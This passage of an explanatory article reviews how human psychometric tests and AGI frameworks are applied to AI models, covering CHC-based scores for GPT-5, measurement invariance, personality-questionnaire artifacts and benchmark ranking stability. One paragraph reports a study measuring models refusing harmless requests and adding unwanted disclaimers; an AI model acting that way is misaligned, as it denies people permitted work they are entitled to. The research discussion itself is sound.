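| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep what it learned in one conversation and use it later. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers often hide this weakness by putting a lot of text into the prompt. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say these can give an illusion of general ability.

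GPT-5's score of 4 out of 10 for working memory also seems inconsistent with GPT-4o's score of 150 on the Wechsler working-memory index. Unlike the Wechsler subtests, the tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues describe include sounds, images, long videos and navigating a place. Similar models can score high on one test and low on another, even when both tests have the same label from CHC theory.

GPT-5's total of 57 is out of 100, a score that Hendrycks and colleagues say represents someone who has mastered all the areas tested. That is a higher standard than having a degree, so many graduates would presumably score below 100, and a total of 57 does not mean that GPT-5 has 57 percent of a person's intelligence. The framework is a list of tasks that anyone can use to grade a model, and the researchers accept that different people may reach different scores.

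The scores are more than a year old, and OpenAI has released several newer models, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on them.

### Objections to the weights and the abilities

CHC theory does not specify how much weight each ability should get. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists developed the theory independently of AI, but that adapting the tests and choosing the weights were separate decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

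Some of the smaller weights are hard to defend. A natural-sounding voice is worth 3 of the 100 points, while visual reasoning, which includes mental rotation and folding shapes, is worth 2. A model could fail every mental-rotation question in LEVANTE-bench and lose at most 2 points.

The choice of abilities matters as much as the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory, but it gives half of its generality score to sensorimotor ability (sensing and moving). A chatbot with no sensorimotor ability would therefore score at most 50 percent, even if it were perfect at everything else.

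Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the scores. A sum lets strength in one ability make up for complete failure in another, but a person who could not form new memories would be severely impaired however much mathematics they knew. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the same concern and recommend publishing a model's ten scores along with the total.

Fourati's solution is to combine the ten scores with a range of averages, some of which penalise weak abilities heavily. The result for GPT-5 is 24 percent, compared with 58 percent for the ordinary average. (The first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58.)

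One of Fourati's averages is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero would make the result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001 and gets 16 percent for GPT-5. If the replacement were 0.01, the result would be about 39 percent. The divergence scores in LEVANTE-bench had the same weakness. Fourati is right that an average can hide a serious failure, but the ten separate scores show it more clearly than another average does.

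### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a framework with the same aim. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten "cognitive faculties" and propose a procedure for testing AI systems on them. They draw on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychology. Their team includes Isaac Galatzer-Levy, who led the study that gave models the Wechsler adult scale.

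The framework came without a finished set of tests. The company announced a competition to build them on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

Burnell had already led a factor analysis of language models in 2023. According to Kearns, it covered 29 models and found three correlated factors, which the researchers called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. This finding is no more secure than Krakauer's results from 19 models, but it is a reminder that the number of factors depends on which tests and models a researcher includes.

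### What a general factor can predict

If models have a general factor, their scores on some tasks should predict their scores on others, and they do so fairly well. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, such as using software step by step, from only weaker models' data and scores on simpler benchmarks.

Kearns tested whether models' scores on each of the 19 tasks could be predicted from their scores on the other 18. For each task, Kearns estimated the relationship using the weakest 80 percent of models on that task, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20 percent. On every task, these predictions were more accurate than those based on the number of parameters. This is further evidence that model size does not fully explain what the tasks have in common, although the predictions used five dimensions of ability instead of one.

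The predictions are still approximate. The average test in Ilić and Gignac's study had a loading of 0.81 on the general factor and a standard deviation of about 20 points. Even if we knew a model's general ability exactly, our prediction of its score on a similar new test would typically be off by

20 × √(1 − 0.81²) = 11.7 points

That is accurate enough to help a company decide which of several models to try first, but not to establish whether a model can do a particular job.

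Predictions are much less reliable for tasks unlike those in the original tests. In LEVANTE-bench, for example, a model's vocabulary and mathematics scores would not have predicted its mental rotation score.

A general factor also doesn't imply that training a model on one skill will improve another. In the invented example, history and programming scores correlate at 0.73, but extra lessons in history would do nothing for programming. A general factor in models also need not be the same as the one in people. Ilić and Gignac's results give some reason to doubt that measurement invariance would hold, since the models' scores did not even group the tests into the abilities found in people.

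## The proposal to stop evaluating AI with human tests

Few of the researchers who give human tests to models check for measurement invariance first. In a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using these tests on AI and develop new ones for it. They compare current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

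### Why a score may lose its human meaning

The argument starts with calibration. Test makers base their evidence for what a score means on the answers of a particular group, such as English-speaking adults. A test can fail even for people outside that group. For example, the SAT, an American university entrance exam, would be a poor way to assess young children.

Psychologists calibrate their tests on people, so the loadings may not transfer to a model. A question that mostly measures reasoning in people may measure something else in a model. The construct may not transfer either. Psychologists define personality by differences in how people think, feel and behave, and people have bodies and live among other people. Models might differ from each other in stable ways that a word like "extraversion" doesn't describe.

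Sühr and colleagues conclude that a model's score on a human test can't be interpreted as a person's would be until someone repeats the calibration and validation for models. They don't claim to have shown that models lack personality or intelligence. They accept that nobody can prove a model has no personality, and argue that the evidence has to come from those who claim the tests measure these traits in models.

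### The same total from different loadings

An invented test shows what can go wrong. It has one part with word problems and one part with picture puzzles, and each part is worth 30 points. R is a test-taker's reasoning ability, and M is the amount of text resembling the word problems in a model's training data. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average, and the example ignores luck.

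| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 10 + 3R | 10 + 6M |
| Picture puzzles | 10 + 3R | 10 |
| Total | 20 + 6R | 20 + 6M |

A person with R = 1 scores 13 on each part, for a total of 26. A model with M = 1 scores 16 and 10, which is also 26. Suppose both then take a new kind of puzzle that depends only on reasoning, with an expected score of 50 + 10R. We can predict that the person will score 60. The model's total doesn't help us predict its puzzle score, because the total depends on M, which is unrelated to R in this example.

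If the developer then trains the model on more word problems, M might rise to 2 and the total to 32. A person with a total of 32 should score 70 on the new puzzle, but the extra training has not improved the model's reasoning. Real tests are unlikely to divide this neatly, but even a partial difference in loadings would make the prediction based on human data less certain than it appears.

### Claims that could turn out to be wrong

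Sühr and colleagues also want researchers to test their claims in ways that could refute them. They borrow this demand from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wrote that a good theory should face "grave danger" of failing.

Many studies of models' personalities don't meet this standard. In a typical study, a model answers a questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5, and its average scores are close to people's. But questionnaires mix items such as "is talkative" with reversed ones such as "tends to be quiet". A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 for the first item and 6 − 4 = 2 for the second, so its average is 3. In one reference sample, people's averages on the five main personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A model could therefore get human-like scores even if its answers didn't depend on the questions. If its averages were different, the researchers could still say that it had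 a different personality.

A stronger case would link the score to many other observations, in what Meehl and Lee Cronbach called a nomological network. For example, people with high scores on a depression questionnaire should be more likely to have a diagnosis of depression. The less likely a prediction is to come true if the theory is false, the more its success supports the theory.

Sühr and colleagues apply this to an imaginary benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on it also do well on other benchmarks. This is weak evidence, since scores on most benchmarks rise with training compute. If the other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, a correlation with them even counts against IntelliBench. Sühr and colleagues say anyone who uses a human word like "intelligence" should show that the score also relates to the things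 intelligence relates to in people.

Researchers who have checked whether human test scores predict how a model behaves have often found that they predict it poorly. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and some of the correlations were negative, so someone who used one of these tests to choose the less prejudiced model could end up with the more prejudiced one.

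### One questionnaire item in people and in GPT-4

Sühr and colleagues show how a loading can differ by using the personality-questionnaire item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to indicate open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, and the item loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism (0.24). With standardised scores, the squared loading is the share of variance that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36 percent of the variance in people's answers and 6 percent in GPT-4's.

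The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a standardised loading also depends on how much the test-takers differ. In the human sample, open-mindedness contributes 0.36 of the item's variance and everything else contributes 0.64. Suppose the item works in exactly the same way for GPT-4, but its runs differ in open-mindedness only about a third as much as people do (0.34 times, to be exact). The trait's contribution then falls to 0.36 × 0.34², or 0.042, and its share of the variance to

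0.042 / (0.042 + 0.64) = 0.06

That is the 6 percent that Sühr and colleagues found. A hundred runs of one model may be more like one person answering a hundred times than like a hundred people. GPT-4 gave the same answer on every run to 18 of the 60 items, and the researchers had to drop those items. They accept that treating one model as a population is disputable. They also report that invariance failed when researchers created more variety, for instance by starting each run with a random answer.

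*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) avoids the problem by treating each of 56 models as one test-taker and comparing them with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality questionnaire. The test depends on pairs of opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". If answers reflect a trait, test-takers who agree more with the first kind of statement should agree less with the second, giving a negative correlation. If some test-takers simply prefer high numbers and others low ones, the correlation should be positive.

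For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. Under the researchers' measurement model, the share of the differences between test-takers that comes from this bias is

(1 + r) / 2

which gives 9 percent for people and 84 percent for models. Across all five traits, the share was 9 to 16 percent for people and 81 to 90 percent for models. The trait claim could have passed this test, and it failed clearly. The ten commercial models were less biased than the open ones, but on most traits still more biased than people.

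### Item properties in ability tests

These failures don't necessarily apply to tests of reasoning or reading, which have right answers, unlike personality questionnaires. For example, a model that always picks high numbers will not do well on an arithmetic test.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from an ability test in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*. They used 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams. The publisher had measured each question's discrimination by trying it out on students. Chen, Li and colleagues had 42 models answer the questions under four prompts and calculated each question's discrimination from the models' answers. Within each level of English difficulty, the two sets of values had a rank correlation of only 0.231.

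A question that separates strong students from weak ones often does little to separate strong models from weak ones. The mismatch may be partly technical, because the researchers had to record a discrimination of zero whenever all the models got a question right or all got it wrong. But the correlation is low enough that it is risky to assume the human loadings apply to models.

Human ratings of difficulty seem to transfer better to models. *RIDE* (2025) tested 35 models on 2,000 mathematics problems and found a correlation of −0.52 between accuracy and the difficulty levels people had assigned. Problems that people consider harder therefore tend to be harder for models too, but with many exceptions.

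### What counts as one test-taker

Repeating the calibration for models would be hard, and Sühr and colleagues leave four problems open. The most basic is what to count as one test-taker. Researchers have treated a model as an individual, as a population whose members are its runs, and as a source of many characters created by prompts. The choice determines whether a statistic such as a loading describes how one model varies, as when it is calculated from 100 runs of GPT-4, or how models differ, as when it is calculated from 56 models.

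Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, suggest using the variation in a model's answers to decide whether to treat it as one person or as a population. One person's answers vary a little from day to day, while different people's answers vary much more. Researchers could therefore treat a model as one person if its answers vary about as much as one person's, and as a population if they vary as much as a group's. Wang and colleagues admit that nobody knows where to draw the line. They also ask whether a model is still the same "person" after further training.

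The next problem is which models would form a representative sample. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500, but many come from the same few base models. A sample could instead include only models that people use, or give more weight to the popular ones. Each choice would produce a different norm, so the same model could be above average under one and below average under another.

Models also change so fast that any norm would soon be out of date. The best BabyVision score rose by about 40 percentage points within a year, so a model could go from far above average to far below it in that time. Sühr and colleagues think researchers may need a form of measurement that doesn't require a fixed population.

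The last problem is deciding which constructs to measure. Measuring anxiety in a model may be meaningless, and some traits that matter in models may have no human equivalent.

Sühr and colleagues adopt a strict definition of validity, under which a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Psychologists needed decades of experiments to establish that working memory and short-term memory are distinct. Researchers who study models have a big advantage, because they can change the training data, the prompt or the order of the answer options and see whether the score changes as their theory predicts.

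### A paradox that comes from the marking

In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) claims to have shown that CHC theory is fundamentally incompatible with language models. Reddy gave models questions on four CHC abilities and marked the answers twice, once by giving credit only for exact matches with the expected answer and once with an AI judge that was supposed to ignore style and length. The two sets of marks had a correlation of just 0.175.

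For mathematics, the exact-match rule is enough to explain the gap. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 98 percent when the judge marked its answers and 30 percent under exact match. If the expected answer is "Paris", the exact-match rule gives zero to a model or a child who replies "The capital of France is Paris". This is a fault in the marking, so the gap is not evidence for or against CHC theory.

On the general-knowledge questions, every model scored 100 percent by exact match, but the judge gave them between 25 and 62 percent. An answer that exactly matches the expected one must be correct, so at least one set of marks is wrong. The perfect scores also conflict with Reddy's own example, in which the reply about Paris gets zero by exact match, and with the abstract's statement that accuracy on these questions approached zero. The judge's printed instructions, the most important part of the method,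 assign 1.0 to both correct and incorrect answers, though this may be only a misprint.

The IQ scores are no more reliable. GPT-4 got an IQ of 99 and Claude 3 Opus got 85, although Claude 3 Opus did at least as well on every ability under both marking methods. Scoring errors would explain the contradictions much more simply than Reddy's claim that they prove human theories can't describe machine intelligence. The study supports very little beyond a warning against exact-match marking.

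### Four models answer a shopping survey

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, conclude the opposite, that instruments designed for humans can be valid for models. They gave 248 people and four older models, including GPT-4o, a 13-item survey about product recommendations on Amazon. It asks how useful and easy to use the recommendations are and whether the respondent intends to keep buying there. Each model took the survey 500 times. To vary the answers, the researchers began each run with a randomly chosen answer to a random question and had the model continue from there.

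GPT-4o's loadings ranged from 0.86 to 0.94, similar to the human range of 0.78 to 0.93. However, the items within each group are very similar. For example, one says that the person will buy from Amazon next time, and another says that they will definitely buy from it again. A model given a random 6 for one item can produce a high score for the other just by recognising the similarity. The loadings show that the model can recognise related questions, which is a real skill, but they don't measure its shopping habits, because it has none.

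The models also differed from people in what predicted the intention to buy. In people, ease of use was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.65 against 0.22 for usefulness. In all four models, usefulness was the stronger predictor, and the coefficient for ease of use was between 0.11 and 0.30. Li and colleagues count this as agreement because all the coefficients were positive and statistically significant. Almost anyone would expect both to be positive, so this test was unlikely to fail. A company that relied on the models' answers would work on usefulness when ease of use matters more to buyers.

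### Constructs designed for AI

Li and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues to support their approach, but Wang and colleagues are wary of reusing human tests and want to keep psychology's methods while dropping the assumption that models have human traits.

The proposal has three stages. Researchers first identify a construct, either from expert observation or by looking for patterns in many models' scores. They then write questions that depend on it, and finally check that the scores are stable and predict something useful. One candidate construct is confabulation, the tendency to produce false information without meaning to deceive. It is common in models but rare in people, where illness is usually the cause. Some human indicators of ability could mislead when applied to models. Fast processing, for example, goes with high ability in people, but small models are usually faster than large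 ones without being more able.

The best argument for constructs is that nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it will be given. A car company can test driving directly, but someone who wants to know how a model will handle unfamiliar maps, rotated shapes and engineering drawings could use a good measure of spatial reasoning. If the three stages succeed, this argument justifies claims such as "this model is better at spatial reasoning and will probably do better on new spatial tasks". It also allows comparisons with people, provided that researchers check each question for differential item functioning between people and models. It doesn't justify assigning an IQ or a human percentile to a model that took a test without those checks.

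New constructs don't guarantee success, though. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduced 300 questionnaire items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The answers from 25 models formed five consistent factors. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' self-descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded.

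The questionnaire had passed the usual internal checks, which shows that a test can be consistent without being valid. An ability test has an advantage because the model has to do the task instead of describing itself. Its makers would still have to show that the score predicts performance on other tasks.

### Rankings without a trait

Sühr and colleagues discuss Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) as the main alternative view. Hardt accepts many of the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that test scores can mislead us when we compare people with machines. He defends benchmarks as a good way to rank models, without claiming that they measure anything like intelligence.

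In its summary of the argument, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gives an example involving ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition systems. Other researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of the same size that consists of noisy pictures from the web and is otherwise as different from ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures don't carry over in this way, even between similar datasets.

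If rankings are stable, a developer can use a benchmark to choose the better of two designs without knowing what construct it measures. Sühr and colleagues agree, but point out that the stability depends on training the models on the same data. Today's commercial models are trained on different, mostly secret data. People and models have even less in common, so a child who outscores a model on one task may not outscore it on the next. Hardt's reply therefore justifies many comparisons between models, but none of the claims about six-year-olds.

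Rankings of current models can differ between benchmarks that test the same task. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two cybersecurity benchmarks that both test models on scoring software vulnerabilities but have different rules for extracting and marking answers. Their rankings of the same ten models had an agreement of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ignoring ties, the benchmarks put about 64 percent of the pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

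*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) also found that format affects results. Its rankings agreed fairly well with those from HELM, another evaluation project, on ten shared benchmarks (an average correlation of 0.74). On four that required a free-form answer to match a label exactly, the average was 0.25. These averages are rough because the two sets of results shared only three models.

The mix of questions can also decide a ranking. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose one model gets 90 percent right in law and 50 percent in chemistry, and another gets 70 percent in law and 90 percent in chemistry. The first scores 84 percent on the two subjects together, and the second scores 73 percent. If the subjects had equal weight, the second would lead, 80 percent to 70. Either ranking is useful to someone who wants that mix of subjects,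 but neither shows which model is more intelligent.

### Finding failures with human tests

A human test can also expose a failure without measuring a trait. Meyer and colleagues learned almost nothing about models' personalities from a personality questionnaire, but its reversed items revealed a bias in how the models answer. The researchers think human psychology can help expose such problems, even if models turn out to need their own tests.

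The same is true of ability tests. GPT-5 rarely solved KidGym's three-door mazes by the shortest route, while adults nearly always did. That result holds for those mazes under that prompt, and it doesn't depend on measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues' argument is narrower than their title, because they accept that comparing models with people on human tests can give valuable insights into what models can do.

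Invariance becomes necessary when someone attributes the failure to the model having a low level of a human ability. GPT-5 may be bad at planning, but some models' KidGym scores also depended on whether the prompt allowed written reasoning and on how sharp the pictures were. To fix a failure, a developer has to find out which of these is the cause, and can do so by changing the prompt or the picture and rerunning the test.
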